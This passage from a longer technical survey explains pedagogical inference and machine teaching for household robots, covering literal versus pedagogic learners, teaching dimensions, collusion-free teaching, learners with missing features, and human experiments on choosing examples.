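A robot can learn from an example its owner picks and also from the fact that she picked it. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) illustrates this with a teacher who wants to convey the even numbers. The sequence 2, 2, 2 is correct but unhelpful, and 2, 4, 6 is much better. "Any number below ten" also fits 2, 4, 6, but a helpful teacher who meant that would probably have included an odd number. In pedagogical inference, the teacher picks examples based on what the learner will infer from them, and the learner takes that into account.

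The inference goes wrong if nobody was teaching. Someone may list 2, 4 and 6 only because those numbers came to mind first. A robot's designer therefore has to decide whether the robot should assume that it is being taught. A literal human tries to do the task well, not to teach, and a literal learner assumes that the human is literal. A pedagogic human chooses actions that will inform a literal learner, and a pedagogic learner (some papers call it pragmatic) assumes that the human is pedagogic.

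### How the teacher and the learner reason about each other

Shafto and Goodman modelled pedagogical inference as a loop in 2008. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, write the loop as two equations:

P_L(h | D) ∝ P_T(D | h) · P(h)

P_T(D | h) ∝ P_L(h | D) · P(D)

P_T(D | h) is the probability that the teacher picks the examples D to convey the hypothesis h, and P_L(h | D) is the probability the learner assigns to h after seeing D. P(h) represents the learner's starting preferences, and P(D) represents the teacher's. The symbol ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to add up to one. Each equation depends on the result of the other, so the calculation starts with a simple teacher and alternates between the equations until neither result changes.

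In an example from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019), a robot watches its owner walk to the far side of a garden and has to infer whether walking on the grass is acceptable. It already knows that walking on the pavement is. A literal owner is equally likely to take either route if the grass is acceptable, and always takes the pavement if it isn't.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is fine, and sees the owner take the pavement. A literal robot lowers its probability that the grass is fine to ½ / (½ + 1) = 1/3. Now suppose the grass is fine and the owner wants the robot to know it. Walking on the grass would convince the robot completely, while taking the pavement would leave it at 1/3. By the second equation, she picks the grass three times as often as the pavement, which is a probability of 3/4. A robot that expects this treats her taking the pavement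 as stronger evidence that the grass is not fine, and lowers its probability to ¼ / (¼ + 1) = 1/5.

| Round | Chance that she walks on the grass if it is fine | Robot's belief that the grass is fine after seeing her on the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Pedagogic, first round | 3/4 | 1/5 |
| Pedagogic, second round | 5/6 | 1/7 |

Further rounds bring the belief closer and closer to zero. In the end, taking the pavement simply means "keep off the grass".

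### How many examples this saves

In the earlier example of the box of 50 letters, a literal learner needs all 50 labels to establish that there is nothing to keep, while a learner that expects help needs only one label.

Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2008), in *Teaching Dimensions Based on Cooperative Learning*, introduced a measure of this saving, the recursive teaching dimension. It comes from teaching the hypothesis space in layers:

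1. Find the hypotheses that are easiest to teach, note how many examples they need, and set them aside.
2. Work out how many examples the remaining hypotheses need when the teacher only has to tell them apart from one another.
3. Repeat until no hypothesis is left.

The recursive teaching dimension is the largest number of examples that any layer needs. In the box of letters, the first layer contains the 50 hypotheses with one letter to keep, and each needs one example. Only "keep none" is then left, so it needs no examples. The recursive teaching dimension is therefore 1, while the ordinary teaching dimension is 50.

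Rules that combine yes-or-no conditions also become much easier to teach. With six features, a literal learner can need seven examples. Zilles and colleagues found that two are enough for a learner that expects help, however many features there are. To teach "throw it away if it is printed, unsigned and already paid", the owner can show two such papers that differ in every other respect, and the learner assumes that every feature they share matters.

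*Preference-based Teaching* (Gao, Ries and colleagues, 2017) extends this idea by letting the learner rank the hypotheses in advance and pick the highest-ranked one that fits the examples. The teacher then only has to rule out the hypotheses that the learner doesn't rank below the target. In the car example, if the robot always assumes the lowest price limit that fits what it has heard, the single example "$19,000 is acceptable" conveys a limit of exactly $19,000. This works even on a continuous scale, where a literal learner couldn't learn the exact limit from any finite set of examples. For rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a cutoff, six examples are enough, whatever the number of features. On finite hypothesis spaces, the number of examples needed with the best ranking equals the recursive teaching dimension.

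But a robot that takes the lowest limit can underestimate what the buyer would pay. If she mentions $14,500 merely as one price she would pay, this robot concludes that her limit is exactly $14,500, while a literal robot correctly concludes that it is at least $14,500.

### When an example becomes a code

Needing fewer examples is not an achievement if the teacher and the learner have agreed on a code, such as the earlier one in which a blue receipt means "six months" and a green one "seven". Most models of teaching exclude such codes with a test that Goldman and Mathias proposed in 1996. Under this test, the teacher's labels must be true, and once the learner has reached the right hypothesis, further true examples must not lead it to a different one. The colour code fails because an owner with a six-month limit and an owner with a seven-month limit would both throw away year-old receipts,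 so either could truthfully show the learner a blue one and a green one. The learner would then see the same examples from each owner and could not be right about both.

The convention "I'll show you the youngest receipt I would throw away" passes the test. If an owner with a six-month limit also shows a seven-month-old receipt, the learner still infers the limit from the younger one. An owner with a seven-month limit could not truthfully present the six-month-old receipt as one to throw away.

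Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019), in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, prove that a teacher can pass the test exactly when no two hypotheses both fit their combined teaching sets. They call this no-clash teaching, and it needs the fewest examples of any method that passes. One of their examples amounts to a round table with four places, where the learner knows the target is a pair of neighbouring places. A literal learner needs to see both places, but with no-clash teaching the teacher points to one and the learner adds the next one clockwise.

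But adding the next one anticlockwise would also pass the test, so the two sides still need a prior agreement, as they do in CIRL. Recursive teaching is less exposed to this problem. As *Emergence of Pragmatics from Referential Game between Theory of Mind Agents* (2020) notes, the teacher and the learner can each work out the layers without communicating. But they have to start from the same hypothesis space.

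### How people show what they want

People do change their behaviour when they teach. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues ran two experiments that compared showing a task with just doing it. Their model of showing applies the teacher's half of the loop to whole routes, and predicts that people will favour routes from which a literal observer would infer the right reward function.

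In the first experiment, people moved to one of three goals on a grid. Those who had to show a partner which goal was theirs took a route that pointed away from the other goals in an average of 1.8 out of three trials. People who only had to reach the goal did so in an average of 1.05.

The second experiment used reward functions. Sixty people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), so there were eight possible reward functions. Reaching the goal was worth 10 points. Half the participants earned only their own points, while the other half also earned the points another person scored on a different grid after watching them play. Two people's data were incomplete.

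People who were showing visited a wider variety of safe colours and stayed on coloured tiles even when plain white ones were available. They also went back and forth across safe tiles, returning to a tile 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 times for people who were only doing the task. These habits helped a standard IRL algorithm recover the reward functions more accurately from showing than from doing, even though it assumes that people are only doing the task. A literal learner can therefore benefit from good teaching without expecting it.

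These people lost no points by teaching, because safe tiles took none away, and the two groups earned about the same. An owner who has to carry shopping across the garden may be less willing to walk in circles on the grass. People also don't always teach when asked. In *Show or Tell?* (2020), most of the people who had to teach by demonstration just played for the highest score, much like people playing alone.

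### Robots that expect to be taught

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) builds pedagogical inference into CIRL. The human in its model is noisily rational, but she values an action partly for how it will change the robot's belief and therefore what the robot does next. The robot takes this into account when it updates its belief.

In a simulated kitchen with four recipes, a pedagogic pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time when the human was fairly reliable (β = 5), compared with 46% for a literal pair. With a very unreliable human (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%. But the simulated human always behaved as the robot expected, so these results measure the possible gain when the robot's assumption is correct.

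Brown and Niekum added a similar assumption to inverse reinforcement learning. In their method, BIO-IRL, the robot looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrations look both optimal and informative:

P(D | R) ∝ exp(−λ · gap(D, R)) · Π P(a | s, R)

The product on the right is the usual probability of the owner's actions under the reward function R. To find the gap, the robot runs the SCOT algorithm to see which demonstrations would have taught R best, then compares their informativeness with that of the real demonstrations. A larger λ means the robot assumes more strongly that its owner chose informative demonstrations, and λ = 0 gives ordinary Bayesian IRL.

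In the six-cell room, the best way to teach a high penalty for the rug is to start from A, where going round takes a long detour. If the owner starts from B instead, the robot takes this as evidence against a high penalty. That inference is sensible if she is an expert teacher, but if she started from B only because she happened to be there, it makes the robot more likely to drive over a rug that she cares about.

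Brown and Niekum tested BIO-IRL on a task in which a robot sorts balls into four bins, with 50 random reward functions. The robot learned from fewer demonstrations with BIO-IRL than with ordinary Bayesian IRL. SCOT generated all the demonstrations, so this teacher, too, was exactly the kind that BIO-IRL assumes.

### Why the literal assumption is safer

A robot can mistakenly read too little into the actions of a person who is teaching it, or too much into the actions of a person who isn't. Milli and Dragan prove that the second mistake is at least as bad as the first in any game where the person and the robot share the same payoff.

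Let U(H, R) be the payoff when human H plays with robot R. The theorem concerns two humans and two robots:

- H₀ is the literal human.
- R₀ is the literal robot, the best possible partner for H₀.
- H₁ is the pedagogic human, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does. She need not be perfect.
- R₁ is the pedagogic robot, the best possible partner for H₁.

The ranking is

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁),

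and each step follows directly from a definition.

1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because no robot does better with H₁ than R₁.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because no robot does better with H₀ than R₀.

Together, steps 2 and 3 show that a literal robot with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human.

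Suppose a shortcut across the garden's grass is worth 3 if the grass is fine and −1 if it isn't. After seeing its owner on the pavement, the literal robot assigns a probability of 1/3 to the grass being fine. The shortcut is then worth 3 × 1/3 − 2/3 = 1/3 on average, so the robot takes it. The first-round pedagogic robot assigns a probability of 1/5, which makes the shortcut worth −1/5 on average, so it stays on the pavement. The average payoffs of the four pairs, in the order of the ranking, are 1.125, 1, 1 and 0.75.

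The theorem compares two mistakes, but the choice of which robot to build also depends on how many people teach. Here the pedagogic robot gains 0.125 with each owner who teaches and loses 0.25 with each who doesn't, so it is the better choice only if more than two thirds of owners teach.

### What happened with real people

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the routes from Ho and colleagues' second experiment. Each robot watched a person's route and guessed which of the eight reward functions was the true one. The pedagogic robot used a leading model of how people teach, whose settings earlier researchers had chosen to match human demonstrations.

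As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The theorem also predicts that the pedagogic robot will do better than the literal robot when people teach, but it was slightly less accurate, though the difference was not significant. With simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot did do better.

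One explanation is that some people in the teaching group weren't teaching in the way the model describes. Of the people who were just doing the task, 89.7% fitted the literal model better than the pedagogic one. Of those who were trying to teach, only 70.0% fitted the pedagogic model better. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% followed the pedagogic model and the rest followed the literal one, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

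This mixture explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one. The real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways, which the literal robot handled better. The experiment had only about 30 people in each group and used a single kind of grid, so it can't show how common this is elsewhere.

### Estimating how much each person teaches

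A robot could estimate how pedagogic each person is instead of making one assumption about everybody. Milli and Dragan tested a version of this with a model in which people choose each action pedagogically with probability α and literally otherwise. The best single value for the teaching group was α = 0.5, which predicted their actions far better than either pure model. Yet a robot that used the mixture was no better at inferring their reward functions. The plotted results use the same α for everyone, so they don't show whether a robot could do better by learning one person's habits over a long time.

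A better model of people can fail to help, as it did here, because predicting an action and inferring a goal are different tasks. A good prediction gives a high probability to what the person did, given her goal. Inferring the goal depends on how much more likely the action is under one goal than under another. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model can be better than another at predicting actions and worse at inferring goals.

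Their example has two goals and three actions. The goals could be, for instance, those of a sentimental owner and a tidy owner, who can each frame a card, put it in a drawer or bin it. In data on nine cards, sentimental owners framed two and put one in a drawer, while tidy owners put two in a drawer and binned four. The two models agree about sentimental owners but not about tidy ones.

| Model 1 | Frame | Drawer | Bin |
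|---|---|---|---|
| Sentimental | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Tidy | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

| Model 2 | Frame | Drawer | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentimental | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Tidy | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly, and it gives the nine actions a probability four times as high as Model 2 does. For inference, only the drawer matters, because framing and binning each reveal the owner under both models. If the robot considers the two kinds of owner equally likely beforehand, Model 1 leaves it undecided about each card in the drawer. The probability it gives to the true owners of all three is (1/2)³ = 1/8. Model 2 makes a tidy owner twice as likely as a sentimental one, and two of the three cards did belong to tidy owners. Its probability is (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27, which is higher. (Milli and Dragan print the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the result, but their tables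 give 2.)

Model 2 does better because its mistake cancels another one, the robot's assumption that there are equal numbers of each kind of owner. In fact, six of the nine cards came from tidy owners. With the right proportions, Model 1 would also reach 4/27, and Model 2 would drop to about 0.128. The example shows that improving one part of a robot's model of people can make its conclusions worse while another part is still wrong, and with real owners some other part usually will be. It doesn't show that accurate models are bad for inference in general.

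### What a literal robot can miss

Reading people literally also has a drawback, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes in reply to such doubts about pedagogic robots. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point.

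A block at the side fits both shapes. If the robot starts with a probability p that the person wants A, seeing her place a block there raises that probability only to 2p / (1 + p), even if she never makes mistakes. With p = 0.2, that is 1/3. The literal robot still expects B, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. She could not have prevented this by placing her one block differently. A pedagogic robot reads "side" as A and "top" as B, so she can get either shape whatever the robot believed at first. Lazarski and Fisac argue that this gives people more control over the robot even when its model of them is inaccurate.

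The robot gives that control only to people who use the signal. Somebody who wants B and has no thought of signalling may well place her block at the side, and the pedagogic robot will then build the wrong shape. With p = 0.2, the average scores are:

| | Person who signals | Person who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |

In this game, the pedagogic robot is worth building if more than half of its users signal. The paper's tests were simulations, so they don't show how many people would signal.

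A literal robot can also make up for its caution if it has time to keep watching before it acts. In the garden, after seeing its owner take the pavement on five walks, it would put the probability that the grass is fine at 1/33. In the block game, however, it has to act after seeing a single move.

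## When the teacher is wrong about the learner

The second premise of the argument for human-chosen examples was that the teacher knows the learner's hypothesis space and how it learns, and that the target lies in that space. An owner seldom knows this much about her robot. How much this hurts her teaching depends on what she is wrong about.

### Teaching and exploring in one simulation

Yang and Shafto (2017), in *Teaching Versus Active Learning*, compared ideal teaching with ideal active learning on the same task, then gave either the teacher or the learner false beliefs. The task uses a two-by-two grid with two black cells and two white ones, which allows six patterns. A concept is a set of patterns, and the learner has to work out which of two concepts a hidden pattern came from. The learner sees one cell at a time. An active learner picks the cell with the highest expected information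 gain. In the teaching version, a teacher who knows the concept but not the pattern picks the cell, and the learner takes into account that the teacher is trying to help.

In this concept space, cells make up patterns and patterns make up concepts. Two concepts can share a pattern, as "bird" and "sea animal" share the penguin. Yang and Shafto call the number of shared patterns the ambiguity. They define the misalignment between two versions of the concept space, such as the teacher's and the learner's, as the smallest number of patterns one would have to add, remove or move to make the versions the same.

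When the teacher and the learner both had the correct concept space, teaching never did worse on average than exploring. The two methods tied when the concepts shared no patterns. With three shared patterns, the learner's final probability for the right concept was about 30% higher with teaching than with exploring.

Both learners have seen all four cells by the end, but the taught learner still leads because it also draws conclusions from the order in which the teacher uncovered them. That order works as a code, which can fail if the teacher and learner don't share the same assumptions.

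Yang and Shafto tested this with concepts that shared one pattern. When the learner had the wrong concept space, teaching and exploring did about equally well on average, but their results could differ enormously on single trials. In the worst trials, the learner gave the right concept a probability of 0% after teaching and over 80% after exploring. This happened when the learner believed that one concept contained all six patterns and the other just one. If an exploring learner sees that one pattern, it should favour the smaller concept by six to one, a probability of about 86%. The taught learner misread the teacher's choice of cells and ruled out the right concept.

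When the teacher had the wrong concept space, teaching was roughly 10 to 20% worse than exploring while learning was under way and at most about 10% worse at the end. If only one or two patterns were out of place, teaching still ended up better than exploring, by less than 5%.

### Which method to prefer, and in which order

Yang and Shafto recommend teaching when little is known about the learner, because it may be much better than exploring and is unlikely to be much worse. They recommend exploring when the teacher and learner are known to be moderately misaligned.

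The results support the first recommendation only weakly. The 30% lead required perfect agreement, and even a small misconception in the learner removed most of the benefit of teaching. Someone who knows little about a learner has no particular reason to expect perfect agreement. The averages also don't show how bad the worst trials are. A robot that is 50% sure a letter is rubbish might still ask before binning it, but one that is certain would not.

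They also suggest that a learner should explore first and be taught afterwards. In their simulations, teaching helped only after the first cell, but a misinformed teacher did harm from the first cell onwards. They didn't simulate this sequence, but they cite two studies of mathematics lessons that suggest the same.

In the car example, the opposite order works better because it avoids the blind search, which a four-cell grid doesn't require. An acceptable car is also useful evidence even if the buyer knows nothing about how the robot learns, whereas the teacher's first cell in the simulation is partly a signal that the learner can misread. So an owner who doesn't know her robot well can still start with an ordinary example and let the robot ask about the finer distinctions.

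### When the hypothesis space is unknown

An owner who doesn't know the robot's hypothesis space can lose the whole advantage of choosing the examples. *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) proves this with a construction that also works for household papers. Suppose the robot gives each paper three scores, say for how recent, how personal and how official it is. It sorts by only one of them, and the owner doesn't know which.

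| Paper | Recent | Personal | Official | Owner's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | Keep |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | Keep |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 | Keep |
| D | −1 | −2 | −3 | Throw away |
| E | −2 | −1 | −3 | Throw away |
| F | −2 | −3 | −1 | Throw away |

If the owner knew that the robot sorted papers by recency, she could teach it with just A and D, the papers on either side of the cutoff. Since she doesn't know which score it uses, she has to show all six. If she left out A, a robot that sorts by recency might set its cutoff at 1.5 and throw A away. Leaving out any other paper could cause a similar mistake with one of the scores. With 100 possible scores, she would need 200 examples instead of two.

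The teacher can do much better if she sees how the robot would sort the papers and corrects it as she goes. Dasgupta and colleagues show that if the smallest teaching set has t examples, she needs on the order of t · log|X| · log|H| examples, where |X| is the number of cases and |H| is the number of hypotheses. But she also has to check the robot's answer on every case, so she may save little effort.

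In another of their methods, the teacher goes through the cases in random order, asks the learner whether it is sure of each one, and gives the label only if the learner is unsure. This simulates a well-known active learning algorithm. The owner ends up labelling the same cases a questioning robot would have asked about.

### When the robot lacks a feature

The owner may also care about something that the robot cannot represent at all. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, study a learner whose features differ from the teacher's. They measure the possible damage by the teaching risk:

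ρ = max w* · v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

Here w* is the owner's weights, scaled to length 1, and A is the matrix that turns her features into the robot's. Each v is a change in her features that the robot cannot perceive. If the robot has the same features as the owner but with some missing, ρ is the length of the part of w* for the missing features. For an owner with a weight of −0.6 on clutter and 0.8 on handwriting, a robot that cannot recognise handwriting has a teaching risk of 0.8.

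If the robot imitates the owner perfectly, as measured by its own features, its policy's reward falls short of hers by at most ρ times the distance between the two policies' feature totals.

Haug and colleagues give an example in which flawless demonstrations mislead. A corridor has five cells, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 to the owner, and the robot must move one cell left or right at each step. The only feature it has is whether it is in the middle cell. The owner's best policy is to go right and then move back and forth between the last two cells. The mirror-image policy, which goes left, passes through the middle cell equally often on average, so the robot cannot tell which one she means. With a discount factor of 0.9 and every starting cell equally likely, the policies have these values:

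| The owner demonstrates | Value | The robot may do this instead | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going to the right-hand end | 6.2 | Going to the left-hand end | −6.2 |
| Moving between the middle cell and the one to its right | 2.1 | Moving between the middle cell and the one to its left | −2.1 |

To limit the worst outcome, she should give the less impressive demonstration. A robot that copied her moves cell by cell would avoid the problem here, but it would have no basis for choosing its moves in a different corridor.

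Haug and colleagues propose that the teacher add features, for example by installing a sensor. Their algorithm adds the available feature that lowers the teaching risk the most, gives demonstrations, and repeats. In simulated grids, this worked consistently better than adding features at random. Learners often did well even when the teaching risk was fairly high, so the bound is pessimistic. But to use the algorithm, the owner has to know what the robot cannot perceive and how much each missing feature matters to her.

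### Why the robot's questions don't reveal what is missing

A robot that chooses its own questions can learn from an owner who doesn't understand how it learns, but only if the target is in its hypothesis space. Suppose an owner keeps handwritten birthday cards and throws away printed ones, but the robot has no feature for handwriting, so all cards look the same to it. As in the earlier example, it gives even odds to a sentimental owner and a tidy one, and assumes β = 1.

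The robot asks about ten cards, five of each kind, and hears "keep" five times and "throw away" five times. A sentimental owner would keep a card with probability 0.88 and a tidy one with probability 0.27, so these answers are about 23 times as likely if the owner is tidy. The robot is now 96% sure that she is tidy, and it will throw the handwritten cards away. It has little reason to ask again, because the expected information gain of another question has dropped from 0.30 bits to 0.05.

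In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out that even methods that track uncertainty about which hypothesis is right don't account for the possibility that all of them are wrong. In their example, a person pushes a robot's arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot has no feature for distance from the table.

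Their robot therefore estimates β along with the reward function instead of fixing it in advance. If no reward function explains the person's behaviour well, the estimate of β falls, which is a sign that the robot may be missing something. In the birthday card example, an owner who chose at random (β = 0) would be 3.3 times as likely to give those ten answers as a tidy owner with β = 1.

Bobu and colleagues applied the method to demonstrations and physical corrections of a robot arm, in tasks with only a few features. They acknowledge that a wrong hypothesis may explain the person's behaviour fairly well, and the robot will then mistake the missing feature for slight noise. This is more likely with a larger hypothesis space, where the robot may need much more input to detect the problem. A low β also doesn't identify the missing feature, so the owner still has to realise that the robot cannot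 see handwriting.

### Which mistakes do the most damage

Some mistakes about the learner matter much less than a missing feature. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that gives each hypothesis a weight and multiplies it by 1 − η whenever an example contradicts the hypothesis. The learning rate, η, is between 0 and 1. At η = 1, a single contradiction rules a hypothesis out, as in a version space.

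A teacher who misjudges the learner's starting weights does limited harm. If her estimates are all within 20% of the true weights, the learner's final error is at most 1.5 times what she intended. But if she misjudges the learning rate, the learner ends up wrong at least half the time on some tasks.

Suppose the learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses, and every example contradicts the wrong one. A teacher who believes that η is 0.9 expects two examples to reduce the probability of the wrong hypothesis to 1%. If η is really 0.5, the wrong hypothesis still has a probability of 20% after two examples, and it takes seven to get it below 1%. A teacher who believes that η is 0.5 when it is really 0.9 gives seven examples when two would have been enough.

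Devidze and colleagues simulated lessons in telling moths from butterflies and found that most of the damage came from stopping at the wrong time, not from choosing the wrong examples. They suggest checking the learner's real progress before stopping. Small errors in the teacher's model of the learner's features did little harm in this task. The researchers prove that this holds more generally if small changes to the examples seldom change how the hypotheses label them.

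A large difference in how teacher and student see the cases can harm learning more than errors in the labels do. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) had machine teachers teach 480 people to sort items on a grid. The teacher and the student saw the same items in different arrangements, and the teacher revealed one labelled item per category. Students learned about as much from a teacher with no errors and an alignment score of 0.3 as from one with an error rate of 40% and a score of 0.8. The researchers varied the error rate afterwards, in the analysis. The pattern was also less clear when the categories formed columns, because many people didn't simply match each item to the nearest example.

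### Watching the learner

A teacher who is unsure about the learner can watch what it does and adapt. Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018) prove in *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* that adapting does not help with some learners. If the learner may choose any hypothesis that fits the examples, or always chooses by a fixed ranking, a teacher who knows this can do just as well by planning the whole lesson in advance. Adapting can help if the learner prefers to change its current guess as little as possible and the teacher cannot predict which of several equally small changes it will make.

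Suppose a robot treats two rectangular areas of the floor as off limits, but its owner has only one rug. When she shows it that a cell in the extra rectangle is allowed, it shrinks the rectangle just enough to exclude that cell. If she can see the new rectangle, she can pick the next cell to shrink it quickly; otherwise, she may have to show the robot every allowed cell in its original guess. Chen and colleagues also tested an adaptive teacher with 200 human learners. It needed significantly fewer examples than the teachers that didn't adapt, and the gain was large when people had to go from two rectangles to one.

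These proofs assume that the teacher knows the learner's hypothesis space and preferences. When the teacher doesn't know them, watching the learner can help, whatever kind of learner it is, as it helps the owner who doesn't know which score her robot uses.

In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) designed algorithms that teach a reward function and adapt to the learner. One of these teachers has no information about how the learner updates its beliefs. It observes the learner's behaviour, finds the situation where the reward from that behaviour differs most from the reward from its own, and demonstrates what to do there. In a driving simulator, the learner improved much faster than it did with random demonstrations, and almost as fast as with a teacher that had full knowledge of the learner. But after every five demonstrations,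 the teacher had to observe 200 test drives, five on each of 40 roads.

The method also failed when the learner could not represent the reward function. The teacher liked driving in the carpool lane except when police were present, and the learner's reward function could not express that exception. Because the learner never improved on this task, the difference in reward stayed largest there, and the teacher kept demonstrating it. Overall, the learner did worse than with random demonstrations.

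Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2023), in *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, allowed the teacher to see only one test drive before each demonstration. Their teacher picks the road for the test with a version of the value-at-risk score, so it uses active learning to find out about the learner. They counted the demonstrations that a simulated learner needed before its policy loss fell below three thresholds:

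| What the teacher sees | Loss of 2 | Loss of 1 | Loss of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random demonstrations) | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| One test drive on a random road | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| One test drive on a road it picks | 8 | 19 | 46 |
| The learner's whole policy | 5 | 11 | 27 |

A teacher using the standard methods, which assume that the learner stays the same between tests, needed 31, 54 and 102 demonstrations, more than a teacher that picked them at random. Zayanov and colleagues left SCOT out of the comparison because an earlier study had found it no better than random demonstrations in this simulator. SCOT assumes that the learner treats every demonstration as a strict constraint, but this learner adjusts its weights only a little after each one.

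All the adaptive teachers in these driving experiments were programs that had the true reward function. That makes sense for teaching people to drive, but a robot's owner could not delegate her teaching to such a program. It would need her reward function first, and if she could write that down, she could give it straight to the robot. She would have to judge for herself, from a few examples of the robot's behaviour, what it had misunderstood.

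## How well people choose examples in experiments

The third premise was that the teacher can find the best set of examples, and that an example takes the same effort whoever picks it. Even a teacher who understands her robot perfectly may not see which examples would teach it fastest, or may stop too soon. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) notes that little systematic research exists on how people select examples. Earlier studies suggest that people don't pick at random. Adults prefer informative examples, and both adults and children prefer varied examples to similar ones. But an example can be informative without belonging to the smallest set that would teach the learner.

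### Teaching a robot a price

The most direct test is the car-buying experiment by Suh and colleagues. They recruited 481 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each person taught a robot assistant either a price limit of $19,000 or a price range of $1,260 to $1,360. Some people chose all the examples and decided when to stop, some only answered the robot's questions, and some began with their own examples and then answered questions. The researchers told participants that the robot was looking for a single limit or range, and asked them to use as few examples as possible.

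These are the results for people who received no advice on how to teach:

| Who picked | Limit conveyed | Limit conveyed with the fewest labels possible | Range conveyed | Range conveyed with the fewest labels possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 23 of 38 | 12 of 38 | 15 of 37 | 12 of 37 |
| The robot | 37 of 37 | None | 20 of 20 | None |
| The person, then the robot | 38 of 38 | 19 of 38 | 31 of 31 | 12 of 31 |

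About a third of the people who chose all the examples taught as efficiently as the theory allows. But 39.5% of those teaching the limit and 59.5% of those teaching the range stopped before they had conveyed it. The rest succeeded but gave more examples than they needed. A person who taught the limit to within a few dollars still counted as having failed.

### Letting the person start and the robot finish

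The mixed arrangement has three steps:

1. The person may give as many examples as the teaching dimension, which is two for a limit and four for a range. She can stop earlier.
2. The robot checks whether the examples leave only one hypothesis. If they do, the lesson is over.
3. If they don't, the robot asks questions until only one hypothesis is left.

The robot can set the quota in step 1 without knowing the target, because the quota depends only on the hypothesis space. If the person gives a perfect teaching set, the total is TD. If all her examples are true but useless, the robot still has to ask its full AL questions, so the total is at most TD + AL. TD is never larger than AL, so useless examples can at most double the number of labels that active learning alone would need.

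Many people fall between these extremes. Suh and colleagues call somebody a "seed teacher" if their examples aren't the best possible but include at least one acceptable item, so the robot doesn't have to search blindly for one. If the buyer names $1,310 as an acceptable price, the robot needs up to 18 questions to find the two edges of the range, for a total of 19 labels instead of the usual 26. This saves only seven labels, even though a blind search takes 14 questions, because the "no" answers in that search also help to locate the edges.

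Mixed selection took an average of 6.6 labels for the limit and 13.1 for the range, compared with 14 and 26 when the robot asked all the questions. Every participant stayed within the predicted bounds of 2 to 16 labels for the limit and 4 to 30 for the range. Among participants who didn't give a perfect set, the averages were about 11 and 19, so even an imperfect start usually helped.

The arrangement did not make people better at choosing examples. Among those who taught alone, 20 of 38 began with the right two examples for the limit, and 15 of 37 began with the right four for the range. Similar proportions gave perfect sets under mixed selection. But eight of the 20 and three of the 15 then went on to give examples the robot didn't need. The quota prevented these extra examples, and the robot's questions completed lessons that other people would have left unfinished.

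### What the number of labels hides

Choosing an example takes longer than answering a question. In the range task, people answered 17.3 of the robot's questions a minute but chose only 2.8 examples a minute. The whole task took about as long with questions (63 seconds) as with human-chosen examples (56.5 seconds). At 17.3 a minute, 26 answers would take 90 seconds, so Suh and colleagues probably averaged the speeds and the times differently. More than half of the people who chose examples stopped before the robot had learned the range.

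Physical effort can differ too. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), 12 people who answered a robot's comparison questions rated the task's physical demand at 3.8 on average. Another 12, who had corrected a robot by moving its arm through the task, rated it at 31.7 on average. The difference is between two kinds of feedback, though, not between two ways of selecting the same kind.

The table also leaves out mistakes. People gave the wrong label to 4% of the items the robot asked about and 2.2% of the items they chose themselves. Suh and colleagues suspect that people pay less attention to an item on the screen than to one they have typed in. Their main analysis excludes anyone who gave a wrong label, because their theory assumes correct labels. This removed 13 people from the limit task and 46 from the range task.

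The exclusions make questions look more reliable than they were. With 481 recruits and 12 conditions, each condition probably started with about 40 people. Only 20 of those who answered all the robot's questions about the range remained after the exclusions, so about half had probably made at least one mistake. For example, if the buyer mistakenly rejects $17,500 and answers every later question correctly, the robot will conclude that her limit is $17,499. With mistakes included, questions may have failed almost as often as human-chosen examples in the range task. Questions still did clearly better in the limit task, where few people made mistakes.

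### What people believed about the robot

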